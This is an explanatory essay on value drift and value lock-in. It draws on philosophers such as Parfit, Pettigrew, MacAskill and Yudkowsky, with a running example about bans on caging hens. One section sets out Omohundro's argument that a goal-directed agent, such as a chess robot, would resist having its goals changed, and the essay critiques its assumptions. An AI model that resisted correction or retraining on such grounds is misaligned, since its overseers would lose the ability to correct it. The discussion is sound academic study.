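# Value lock-in and value drift: can the values people endorse today be trusted to survive future change?

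## What it means for values to drift, persist or be locked in

The values of a person or a society drift when they change in ways that the people who used to hold them would not approve of. Values lock in when some event leaves only a few of them with any real chance of guiding the long-run future. Both possibilities are a problem for anyone who likes today's values, or the direction they are heading, and assumes that these will last.

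Suppose a woman cares about farm animals. She approves of how concern for animals has grown over her lifetime, welcomes bans on battery cages, the small wire cages in which egg producers keep hens, and expects the trend to continue. After she dies, the concern might keep growing until people decide that a gazelle's suffering in a lion's jaws is as bad as a hen's in a cage, and start re-engineering wild nature to end predation. She would reject that outright. The trend might also reverse, and the cages might come back.

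The predation case is hypothetical, but trends of this kind do stall. After about 1.4 million people backed a call to ban cages in European farming, the European Commission said in 2021 that it would propose a law by the end of 2023. It missed the date, and the General Court of the European Union found in *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026) that the Commission had failed in its duty by setting no new timeline. FarmingUK reported in *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) that leaked plans could give egg producers until then. In California, 63% of voters backed Proposition 12, a law against intensive confinement that has held so far but has needed defending more than once. The pork industry pressed Congress to override it. In 2026 the campaign group Humane World for Animals reported that a Senate committee had left the override out of its draft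 farm bill (*In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*), and it later announced the override's defeat (*Major victory*).

### Three questions about the future of a value

The woman's confidence runs together three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether the values will survive, which is a matter of prediction. Her approval has no bearing on it, so a historian who didn't care about hens could answer it as well as she could, by looking at what keeps such values going and what has ended them before.

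Extrapolation raises the question of whether a trend she has approved of so far will stay within what she approves. A trend can persist and still fail this test. In the predation case, concern for animals never weakens, and its strength is what takes it beyond what she approves. She has judged only the changes she has seen. If the reasons that persuade her also drive the trend, she has some reason to trust the next changes. She has much less if rising incomes or fashion drive it. If values change at random, a series of changes she liked is no guide to the next one.

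The third question, about justification, is whether her approval entitles her to fix these values for other people. Approval seems a weak justification, because people tend to approve of whatever values they grew up with. The philosopher William MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people now would be praising the result as moral progress. He concludes that nobody should lock in today's Western values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he proposes that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded and "morally exploratory" values, but he thinks it would be better to remove the risk of lock-in altogether.

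The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks even that goes too far. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of living or future people. He adds that wanting a plurality of values is different from tolerating people who are close-minded or morally cautious. His objection has force against anyone who picks values for future generations. It seems weaker against removing the risk of lock-in, since that leaves later people with more choices, although being "morally exploratory" is itself a value that many people reject.

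An unrepealable ban on cages would settle the prediction question in the woman's favour, at least for that law, but it wouldn't help answer the other two questions.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | In the animal example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What a person or society cares about for its own sake, together with the moral norms it accepts | Concern for hens; the norm against caging them |
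| Endorsement | Approving of a value, or of a change in values, by the standards one holds now | Welcoming the cage ban |
| Value change | Any alteration in values, with no judgement on whether it is good or bad | Concern for animals grows or shrinks |
| Value drift | Value change that holders of the earlier values would not approve of, whether random or due to causes unconnected with reasons | People stop minding cages because they have forgotten what cages were like |
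| Moral progress | Value change for the better, by a stated standard | The ban, if the standard is less suffering on farms |
| Path dependence | The property of a process whose later state depends on early events that could easily have gone otherwise | One close vote sets the direction of farm law for a century |
| Contingency | How far a value's acceptance depended on events that might not have happened | How likely the norm against cages was to arise without that vote |
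| Idealised values | The values someone would hold after better information and more reflection | What the woman would think of predation after years of study |
| Convergence | Different starting values coming together under reflection, evidence or shared pressures | Farmers and campaigners end up agreeing |
| Entrenchment | Making a rule or value harder to change than ordinary ones | Writing the ban into a constitution |
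| Value lock-in | An event after which far fewer values have any real chance of guiding the long-run future | A world government forms that will never reconsider how it treats animals |

Not all writers use "drift" in this way. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it as any change in an individual's or community's values, and notes that drift can be desirable because people sometimes grow wiser. "Value change" covers that neutral sense, which leaves "drift" for the unwelcome kind.

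The narrower sense has its own difficulty. The woman can fairly call it drift if people come to favour ending predation because the fashion changed. But the label is doubtful if they were persuaded by an argument that would have convinced her too, had she lived to hear it, because the change then conflicts with her present values but fits her idealised ones.

For a similar reason, anyone who uses the term "moral progress" needs to say what standard they are measuring it by. The people who end predation will also call that progress, and they will be right by their own standard.

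### Where the idea of lock-in came from

The modern discussion developed among longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. *What is lock in*, a survey by the group Formation Research, traces part of the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2005 described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, made lock-in part of the definition of an existential catastrophe, describing the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, used the word for a world in which the ruling group or the dominant ideology stays in place indefinitely, perhaps for billions of years, and called the opposite "dynamism". MacAskill's 2022 book brought the idea to a wider public and illustrated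 it with molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, called the history behind that image, "early plasticity, later rigidity", contentious. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do, became central to the subject when Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argued that AGI would make it feasible to preserve values for millions of years or longer.

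### Two definitions of lock-in

Ord defines lock-in by what people can do. It happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's entry *Value lock-in* similarly describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered".

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rejected Ord's definition because applying it requires specifying who might make the change and what options they have, which is often hard. Suppose a government entrusts its cage ban to guardians, human or artificial, whom it has selected or built to oppose repeal. They have the legal power to repeal the ban but never will. Whether repeal is almost impossible depends on whether the guardians' own wishes count as a limit on their options, and the definition doesn't settle this. MacAskill sees the same problem in any definition on which a locked-in society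 *cannot* escape. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes rulers who keep shaping a society the same way forever. They could change their minds but won't, and he regards such cases as among the central ones.

One of Ord's own categories seems to make the difficulty worse. *What is lock in* lists the kinds of lasting dystopia he distinguishes, including the "desired" dystopia, whose inhabitants are misguided in wanting the world they have and are kept from changing it only by their contentment.

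Finnveden and his co-authors instead define lock-in in terms of probability. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial chance. They define *global value lock-in* by applying this to the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, those actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any powerful actor will adopt values from outside it.

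The probabilities here are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as random. If they were instead someone's current guesses, reading a persuasive book about the future could count as a lock-in event. Suppose (the figures are invented) that this observer gives each of twenty moral outlooks a 5% chance of guiding the powerful in the long run. A world government then forms, and two of the twenty now have a combined 98% chance. This counts as lock-in, even though either of the two may still win and no law has become unrepealable.

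Under this definition, lock-in does not require anything to stay fixed. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change greatly over time, but the outcome of the contest could still shape the long run. Lock-in also does not have to be permanent, since the authors are content to use the term for anything that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is. The words "notable" and "much smaller" do not set a sharp threshold. MacAskill accepts this and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence.

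Formation Research prefers a definition that is easier to measure. *What is lock in* defines a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, from one time to a much later one. The Great Wall of China meets this definition. The drawback of this simplicity is that an observer can apply the test only in hindsight, when it is too late to do anything about the result.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's best guess about how society should look from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind, but is unlikely to do so. The uncertainty falls in both cases. The difference hardly matters for predicting what will happen, but it is most of what one would want to know when judging whether the outcome is justified.

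### Drift and lock-in as opposite failures

Making values harder to change guards against drift but tends to increase the risk of lock-in, while keeping them easy to change tends to do the reverse.

Suppose the woman gets her cage ban into a constitution that no majority can amend. The cages cannot come back, but if research later showed that hens did better in a new kind of enclosure than loose in a barn, nobody could allow that enclosure either. Finnveden and his co-authors describe an extreme case, an institution that tries so hard to prevent drift that it forbids all reasoning that might lead to it and so halts philosophy. Such an institution would preserve its mistakes along with its insights.

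Leaving everything open has its own dangers. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research group Forethought, counts as existential catastrophes both a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes and a future in which evolutionary processes wear away everything of value. An open society may also lose its values to someone more willing to lock in their own. MacAskill observes that declining to lock in one's values can therefore look morally reckless, because it risks a later fascist takeover. He also notes that a fascist could reason the same way about liberal democracy.

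Some proposals seek a middle way. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest institutions that resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Formation Research would consider locking in a rule against ever banning criticism. These are probably the best ideas on offer, but they give the woman less than she might hope for. People could still decide to end predation through a free vote after honest reflection. The proposals protect a procedure, and she would have to decide whether she cares more about the procedure or its outcome.

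The two failures can also arrive in sequence, if values drift for a few generations and then lock in wherever they happen to be.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can mainly help with justification. It can establish whether approving of a value gives anyone a reason to preserve it, but not how long people will hold it. Researchers can use formal models to show that certain assumptions are enough to produce drift or path dependence, but someone must then check whether real societies meet those assumptions. Historians can study real societies but have only one run of history, so their claims about what would otherwise have happened rest on comparison and judgement. Even a clear record of upheaval doesn't show that values will keep changing. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but still settles in a single slot.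 Constitutions and endowments are direct attempts to bind successors, but the famous ones are mostly those that lasted. Surveys track what people say they value over decades, which is long enough to detect a reversal but far too short to establish permanence. Experimenters can test whether people foresee changes in their own values, but only over periods short enough for a researcher to wait out, and findings about individuals may not hold for civilisations. Research on advanced AI looks furthest ahead and has the fewest observations to draw on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly make claims about what would be feasible, leaving open how likely anyone is to do it.

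## Whether approving of values now gives a reason to preserve them

Someone who stops caring about a thing usually stops doing much for it, so anyone who cares about it now has an apparent reason to make sure that they, and the people who come after them, go on caring. *The basic AI drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), gives the best-known version of this argument. It is about machines that pursue goals, but most of the reasoning also applies to people.

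### The goal-preservation argument

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If someone tried to change its goal so that it also played checkers, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, an agent that loves books adopts the goal of burning them at an arsonist's suggestion, and so works against what it used to want.

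Suppose an agent scores outcomes by a function U, which represents its present goals, and must decide whether to let those goals change to V. If it keeps U, its later self will choose the action *a* that scores highest on U. If it switches, its later self will choose the action *b* that scores highest on V. No action scores higher on U than *a*, so U(*a*) ≥ U(*b*). Judged by the agent's present goals, switching can never help, and it will hurt unless *b* scores as high on U as *a* does.

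The proof is short because it assumes a lot:

- The agent judges the change only by its present goals, and has no doubts about them.
- The later self is good at pursuing whatever goals it then has.
- Having one set of goals rather than another makes no difference except through the later self's choices.

Omohundro himself lists cases where having a goal has effects of its own. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. One that has lost a war would rather adopt goals that keep some of its old ones than be destroyed. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would hurt it, and let its enemies see that desire, since a credible threat deters attack (he credits this case to Carl Shulman). Omohundro thinks such situations are rare, but people seem to make similar bargains fairly often, such as by adopting a spouse's religion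 to keep a family together.

The assumption about competence can also be false. A farmer who loves hens but wrongly believes cages keep them healthy may treat them worse than a farmer who cares only about the taste of eggs and keeps hens on pasture because their eggs taste better.

The most doubtful assumption is that only present goals count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 now. Erik loves theme parks but expects he won't by then. If only his present tastes mattered, he would have a good reason to pay, but most people would think paying was silly. Philosophers who tie reasons to desires have trouble explaining why. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer notes that some of them treat only current desires as basic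 sources of reasons, and he grants that future reasons sometimes have authority over a present decision.

People can also want their values to change. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and can't see the point of frivolity, but would like to care about it a little more.

Doubt has a similar effect. Suppose the woman from the earlier example, who cares about hens and recoils at the idea of ending predation, suspects she may be wrong about wild animals. Then she wants, in part, to get the question right, and a later self who has studied it for years may serve that aim better than she can, even by rejecting her present view. She would still have reason to resist a change that came from a pill or an advertising campaign, since neither is likely to make her better informed.

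Even where the assumptions hold, the argument gives a reason to preserve a goal only to whoever holds it. The book-burner can use the same proof to conclude that it should protect its love of burning.

### Small changes that each self approves

The argument also assumes that the agent faces the whole change at once. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), considers a change that comes in small steps. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for $1 million, because he is a pacifist and doesn't want the deaths that would follow. Someone then offers him $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1%. This looks like a good deal, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity.

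Gandhi takes the pill and is offered another. He might originally have been willing to drop to 95% of his old pacifism. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is already at 95% and minds a further drop a bit less. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable losing another five points, he ends up going on a violent rampage.

An invented example shows how much the judgements can differ. Suppose each step lowers a commitment by one point and brings a gain of 3, and each self measures its loss as the square of the number of points the commitment has fallen below that self's own level.

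| Steps taken | Total payment | Loss, as the first self counts it | First self's balance | Sum of what each self gained by its own reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | +2 | +4 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | +6 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | −4 | +8 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | −70 | +20 |
| 100 | 300 | 10,000 | −9,700 | +200 |

The first self would accept at most three steps, and at three it only breaks even. But each later self starts from a new baseline, so a self that has already dropped 99 points still sees the next step as a loss of 1 for a payment of 3. Each of the hundred selves gains by its own reckoning, yet the first self counts the result as a disaster, so endorsing each step does not amount to endorsing the whole chain.

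This result depends on the resetting and also on a long move away from a commitment being worse than the sum of the short moves that make it up. If the loss were one per point, the first self would count 100 steps as a loss of 100 against a gain of 300 and would approve of them all. A long move does seem worse than the sum of its parts for pacifism, where a small lapse hardly matters but a large one kills people. This is less obviously true of the number of hens in cages, if each extra hen is as bad as the last.

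Alexander thinks slippery slopes are real when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how to change the rules. He suspects that the Catholic Church reasons this way about giving up traditional practices. He also gives the example of a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight ten more minutes seem worth it, and at ten past they seem worth it again, so he keeps playing until sunrise.

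His remedy is a "Schelling fence", a somewhat arbitrary line that the first self commits to in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. In the invented example, a self that foresees all the later ones can only choose between a hundred steps and none unless it has a fence, so without one it should refuse the first payment. With a firm stop after one or two steps, it keeps its gain of 2. Gandhi needs the friend to enforce the limit because at 95% he would like to move the fence to 90%. Legal precommitment is attractive because it also provides outside enforcement.

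None of this makes the first self right. Suppose a murderer takes pills that each lower his commitment to violence by one point. He too will count a loss of 10,000 at the end, but everyone else will be relieved. Similarly, the woman's horror at an end to predation wouldn't show that people were wrong to end it.

### One person at different ages

Gandhi's oath raises the question of whether an earlier self has any right to bind a later one. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he is afraid that his ideals will fade. So he signs a legal document that will automatically give the land away unless his wife consents to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. "I regard my ideals as essential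 to me," he tells her. Later he loses those ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, a person who receives a promise can cancel it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds the person's judgement, as when a smoker who asked a friend never to give him cigarettes starts pleading for one. But the older Russian is in his right mind. Parfit thinks the wife may refuse him anyway, because of his view of personal identity. On that view, what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, it makes sense to speak of a later self, much as historians speak of medieval England giving way to a different England. The wife made her promise to the young man, and in this sense he is no longer around to release her.

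In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) uses the same reasoning against the young socialist. Parfit holds that people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young socialist has signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over some twenty years, which weakens her commitment. The landowner has also kept many of his younger self's memories and traits, so he should keep some of his power to release her.

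Parfit's paper suggests a reply. He says that his view makes the wife's refusal more plausible without strictly implying it, and that if people can inherit their parents' commitments, later selves can inherit commitments from earlier ones. The older Russian might then inherit the commitment to give land to the peasants along with the estate. This seems to help less than Parfit needs, because if the older man inherits the promises his younger self made, he may well also inherit the promises made to his younger self, along with the power to waive them.

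The philosopher Korsgaard raises a different objection in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argues that even if no deep fact makes a person today the same as the one who will occupy their body later, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time, since they have a single body to act with and plans that take years to carry out. On her view, the young Russian shouldn't treat his older self as a stranger whose wishes he can override. A defender of Parfit could answer that practical unity also comes in degrees, and that a man who drops his central project has lost some of it.

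It may also matter that most readers prefer the young man's ideals. Suppose he had been a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and then became a socialist at fifty. Her promise would be just as binding by Parfit's reasoning, but far fewer people would want her to keep it.

#### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew builds on Parfit's idea but gives every self a say. He treats a person as something like a corporation made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its current chief executive. The value of an option is a weighted average:

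V = *w*₁ × (past self's utility) + *w*₂ × (present self's utility) + *w*₃ × (future self's utility)

Utility here means how highly a self rates the outcome, and the weights add up to one.

His main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Psychologists have found that police training makes people value conformity more, so she expects to come to love a job that she wouldn't like now. Suppose her past and present selves rate police work at 2, her future self as an officer would rate it at 18, and all her selves rate conservation at 6. With equal weights, police work scores (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3, or about 7.3, and beats conservation. It does so whenever her future self gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

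Pettigrew thinks giving all of a person's selves equal weight faces a serious problem, which he calls the Stoic objection: it favours acquiring whatever values one's surroundings already satisfy. Somebody in an oppressive society who could either reduce the oppression a little or learn to like it a lot would have to learn to like it. He calls some conclusions of this kind "monstrous". He proposes giving more weight to selves whose values, on the matters at stake, are closer to one's present values. Approving of a value now then gives it extra weight, but the values of one's other selves still count.

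Pettigrew's proposal works neatly for Fernando, who can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension to charity, and who knows that when he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. If the weights stayed fixed, a sufficiently greedy older Fernando could always outweigh the younger one by wanting the money more intensely. The proposal gives the older Fernando less weight as he becomes greedier. Pettigrew says these effects balance out, but they do so only if the weight falls at least as fast as the intensity rises, and someone has to choose a measure of the distance between his earlier and later values that makes this happen.

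Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes the reverse case, in which a person's later values are better. Fernanda now wants to spend 10% of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she'll prefer to give the money to charity. By Pettigrew's reasoning, she should lock in the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's older self, because that self has better values. Burri adds that Pettigrew can accommodate this, since he never claimed to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But if the weights can depend on which values are morally better, the decision rests largely on a judgement about whether portraits matter as much as charity, and less on Fernanda's approval of her current values.

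#### Whether later approval can settle the matter

All of this supposes that people can tell what their future selves will value. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts it. Some experiences teach people things they could not have imagined beforehand, and some also change what they care about. Becoming a parent may do both. If so, a childless person can't work out how much they will value parenthood by imagining it, and the usual method of rational choice fails. Paul suggests that people decide partly by asking whether they want to discover the new life and the new preferences that come with it.

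Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that parenthood isn't that unimaginable, and that even if it were, a woman could rationally rely on what parents tell her. Paul responds to such proposals by arguing that a person who bases such an intimate choice on other people's reports gives up some authenticity. Harman also considers the difficulty that parents, who are glad their children exist, may mistake this gladness for evidence that having them was a good decision.

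The same difficulty comes up in public policy with nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. Under a popular test, a nudge is legitimate if the people it steers approve of it afterwards. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew reports that Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

In an earlier paper, *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Harman asked when future gladness is a good guide to what to do now. It seems fine to go for a run because one will be glad of it later. In Pettigrew's version of the hard case, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she'll have a different child with no such risk. Almost everyone thinks she should wait, even though she knows that if she conceives now she will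 love that child and be glad she didn't wait.

According to Harman, love for a particular child makes it reasonable to be glad the child exists, even if the decision that led to the child's birth was a mistake. Being glad about an outcome later can therefore be reasonable without being a reason to make the choice that led to it.

Pettigrew goes further and argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is always a bad way to reason, even about the run. Suppose that Deborah will rate whichever child she has at 20 and the child she might have had at 5 (the figures are invented). The gladness argument then supports conceiving now and waiting equally, because she'll be 15 points gladder of her choice either way. The comparison that matters is between the 20 she would give one life and the 20 she would give the other. These are equal, so her present preference for the child without the risk decides it.

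Harman's view of the ordinary case is defensible. Going for a run doesn't usually change a person's values, so their gladness tomorrow is useful evidence of what they care about today, such as their health. Gladness stops being evidence when the choice itself produces it, as usually happens when values change.

### When the later holders are other people

Pettigrew's weights depend on what selves share, such as memories, experiences and a history of sacrifice. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of his view, he suggests that a person may owe some weight to the values of past selves whose sacrifices they benefit from. On the same grounds, later generations might owe something to the campaigners who got hens out of cages. But people born in two hundred years will share no memories with anyone alive now, and they will have a claim to run their own lives.

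The economist Robin Hanson finds it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to move away from ours, as ours have moved away from our ancestors'. He thinks a world government set up to stop this would be more dangerous than the change. In Hanson (2025), *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, he responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As Hanson summarises their argument, nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful, so future AIs will probably want things that have no value for us. He objects that the same argument would count equally against any human descendants changed by culture or natural selection.

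Some people Hanson has talked to say that AI might change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He answers that culture also changes values quickly and makes people very pliable. He also doubts that joy is rare among possible minds and that all influence over them has to come at the start.

His argument works well against anyone who fears AIs with strange values but doesn't mind humans with equally strange ones. It shows only that such a person is inconsistent, though, and they could fix that by worrying about both.

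Some of Hanson's critics call his attitude "value deathism", after people who persuade themselves that death must be good because it is almost impossible to avoid. They argue that a change can be unavoidable without being welcome, and that losing what one values gradually is no better than losing it all at once if the end is the same. This seems correct, but it doesn't quite answer Hanson, who tolerates value change partly because of the drawbacks of preventing it. It also doesn't require freezing values, because most people's values include some idea of what would count as an improvement, and changes of that sort wouldn't be a loss.

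One could also argue that humans value turnover between generations itself. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* attributes a view like this to the blogger Nostalgebraist, who objects that a generation that made itself immortal would freeze history in place. The post disputes the objection on empirical grounds.

Carlsmith has sympathy for both attitudes. Hanson often asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't steer the future towards people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that our gladness is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad that nobody arranged for different values in place of their own, and beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too. This is the same problem as in Deborah's case, but for a civilisation instead of one person.

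Carlsmith proposes asking instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. Then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't give this answer, because he thinks that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should expect to feel the same about our descendants. Carlsmith accepts that anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to exert more control over it, but he still feels uneasy about doing so and thinks that unease should be taken seriously.

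Much of this dispute is about partiality, or whether people may favour their own values because the values are theirs. Every slaveholder could have claimed the same privilege. But a woman who supports a ban on caging hens does so because cages make hens suffer, not because she approves of the ban, and the hens would still suffer if everyone, including her, stopped minding. Her approval reflects what she takes to be a reason and adds little to it. If she is right about hens, later people have the same reason to keep the ban, even if they don't see it, but if she is wrong, the strength of her conviction doesn't give them one. She can't check whether she is right without relying on her own judgement, which is a good reason for her to be humble but not to stop caring.

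Even if she is right, she needs an acceptable way to act on it. In a 2015 guest post on a philosophy blog, the philosopher Rini asks whether people should try to shape the morality of later generations. New tools may make this much easier. Governments can already design institutions so that people drift towards some choices by default, and gene editing might one day affect how readily people trust others or favour their own ethnic group. Rini first gives the case for using these tools, which is that if we can make future people more caring, surely we should, and that some moral projects, like ending racism, will need several generations anyway.

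She objects that we would have to be extremely sure of our morality, and on many subjects nobody could be. Attitudes to sampling and remixing other people's work already differ between generations, and it would be absurd to decide now on the ethics of media that won't exist for a century. Present attitudes may come from bad ideologies, and the people who benefit from the existing order would probably control the tools. Future people might also rightly resent the interference.

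A reader asked Rini whether teaching moral philosophy would count as interference. She answered that societies have already accepted the influence of teaching, which is comparatively small and partly unavoidable. Size doesn't seem to be the only difference. A child can later examine and reject the reasons a teacher gives her, but parents who edit an embryo to make it more trusting also change the person who would do the examining. The woman can defend telling her granddaughter about hens much more easily than she could defend editing the granddaughter's genes, though the granddaughter may listen and still disagree.

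## Whether reflection would lead different starting values to the same place

Suppose the granddaughter listens, thinks about it for twenty years, and decides that people should end predation after all. The woman is horrified, but she knows that her granddaughter has studied far more ecology than she has, heard the other side from someone who cared about it, and had nothing to gain by changing her mind. The woman might reasonably defer to her, as a patient can accept a surprising diagnosis from a good doctor.

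She would then be trusting a process of change rather than a set of values. She could accept results that she would reject today, but she would need some reason to think the process leads to good ones. One reason would be that thoughtful people who start from different values end up agreeing. If they reach different conclusions instead, the granddaughter's may depend mostly on who she happened to talk to. Agreement isn't proof, since people can all make the same mistake, and how much it counts as evidence depends on what makes a value correct.

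### What makes a value correct

This question belongs to metaethics, and the main answers to it have different implications for the future.

| Position | What makes a value correct | What follows for future values |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism with reliable access | Facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and that careful people can discover | Moral beliefs should improve with study, so well-informed later people deserve some deference |
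| Moral realism without reliable access | The same kind of facts, but people have no dependable way to detect them | Values may wander, or settle permanently on a mistake |
| Constructivism and ideal-observer views | The result of a suitable procedure, such as agreement on fair terms or the approval of an informed, impartial observer | Values improve as people come closer to following the procedure, but they converge only if it has a single result |
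| Subjectivism | A person's own preferences, or those they would have after ideal reflection | Later people can be right by their own standards and wrong by those of their ancestors |

The existence of moral truths would not guarantee that people eventually find them. There is a true answer to how many hens were alive in England on 1 May 1750, but nobody is getting any closer to it. A moral realist who expects values to improve has to explain how people detect moral facts and why they would act on them.

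Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) describes the philosopher Michael Huemer's attempt to explain the first part. In his account, everyone starts with biases, such as favouring their own group. At any time, some people are less biased than most, or better at noticing that a bias is arbitrary, and they tend to become leaders, scholars and preachers. Their influence makes society a little less biased, and over centuries moves it towards what Huemer considers the objective truth, a liberal morality of equal respect and little coercion.

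A standard objection is that evolution shaped people's basic moral intuitions without selecting for their truth. Huemer replies that the liberal changes of the past 300 years came too quickly for evolution to explain. Sauer doesn't think this answers the objection, because reasoning that starts from unreliable intuitions can produce unreliable results, even if those results are recent.

Motivation is a separate problem, because a society could stay ignorant of the moral truth on purpose, or know it and carry on as before. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider two views of moral motivation. Internalists hold that sincerely believing something is wrong makes a person at least somewhat averse to doing it. If so, people may avoid acquiring moral beliefs that they suspect would require sacrifices, as they avoid lectures about giving to charity.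 Externalists hold that a person can accept a moral belief and feel no motivation to act on it, as some people agree that they ought to give and never do.

Constructivists and ideal-observer theorists don't need people to detect independent facts, because on their view the right procedure makes its result correct. But they have trouble describing that procedure. An ideal observer is impartial, for example, but they must specify whose interests she weighs impartially. She may well side with the granddaughter if she counts a gazelle's pain the same as a person's, but she may not if she is impartial only among people.

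On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another, relative to a given person, if that person prefers it. On this view, the woman has reason to defer to her granddaughter only about facts. More sophisticated subjectivists judge outcomes by a person's idealised values instead of her present ones, so they allow that her present values could be mistaken too.

### What people would want if they knew more

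In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied this idea to the whole of humanity. He asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its designers could make it do whatever they chose, and proposed that it should do what people would want under better conditions.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred has chosen A, but in an obvious sense he wants B. Yudkowsky extends this from facts to values. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together", so that the estimate includes what they would learn from one another. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. If Fred is really acting out of hatred, and believes that hatred never justifies killing, a Fred with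 less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI shouldn't count killing Steve among his wishes.

Yudkowsky didn't assume that everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree. He named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- **Spread:** the result is unpredictable, perhaps because it hangs on a decision the person hasn't made yet.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other.
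- **Distance:** the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

The AI would act only where many people's wishes cohere. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of people might cancel out a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would need more agreement to steer the world into a particular future than to rule one out. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, though it may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

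These rules give the woman some protection. If she would favour ending predation only after changing so much that her present self couldn't understand her, her wish is a distant one. Re-engineering the world's ecosystems is also the kind of specific project that would need very broad agreement.

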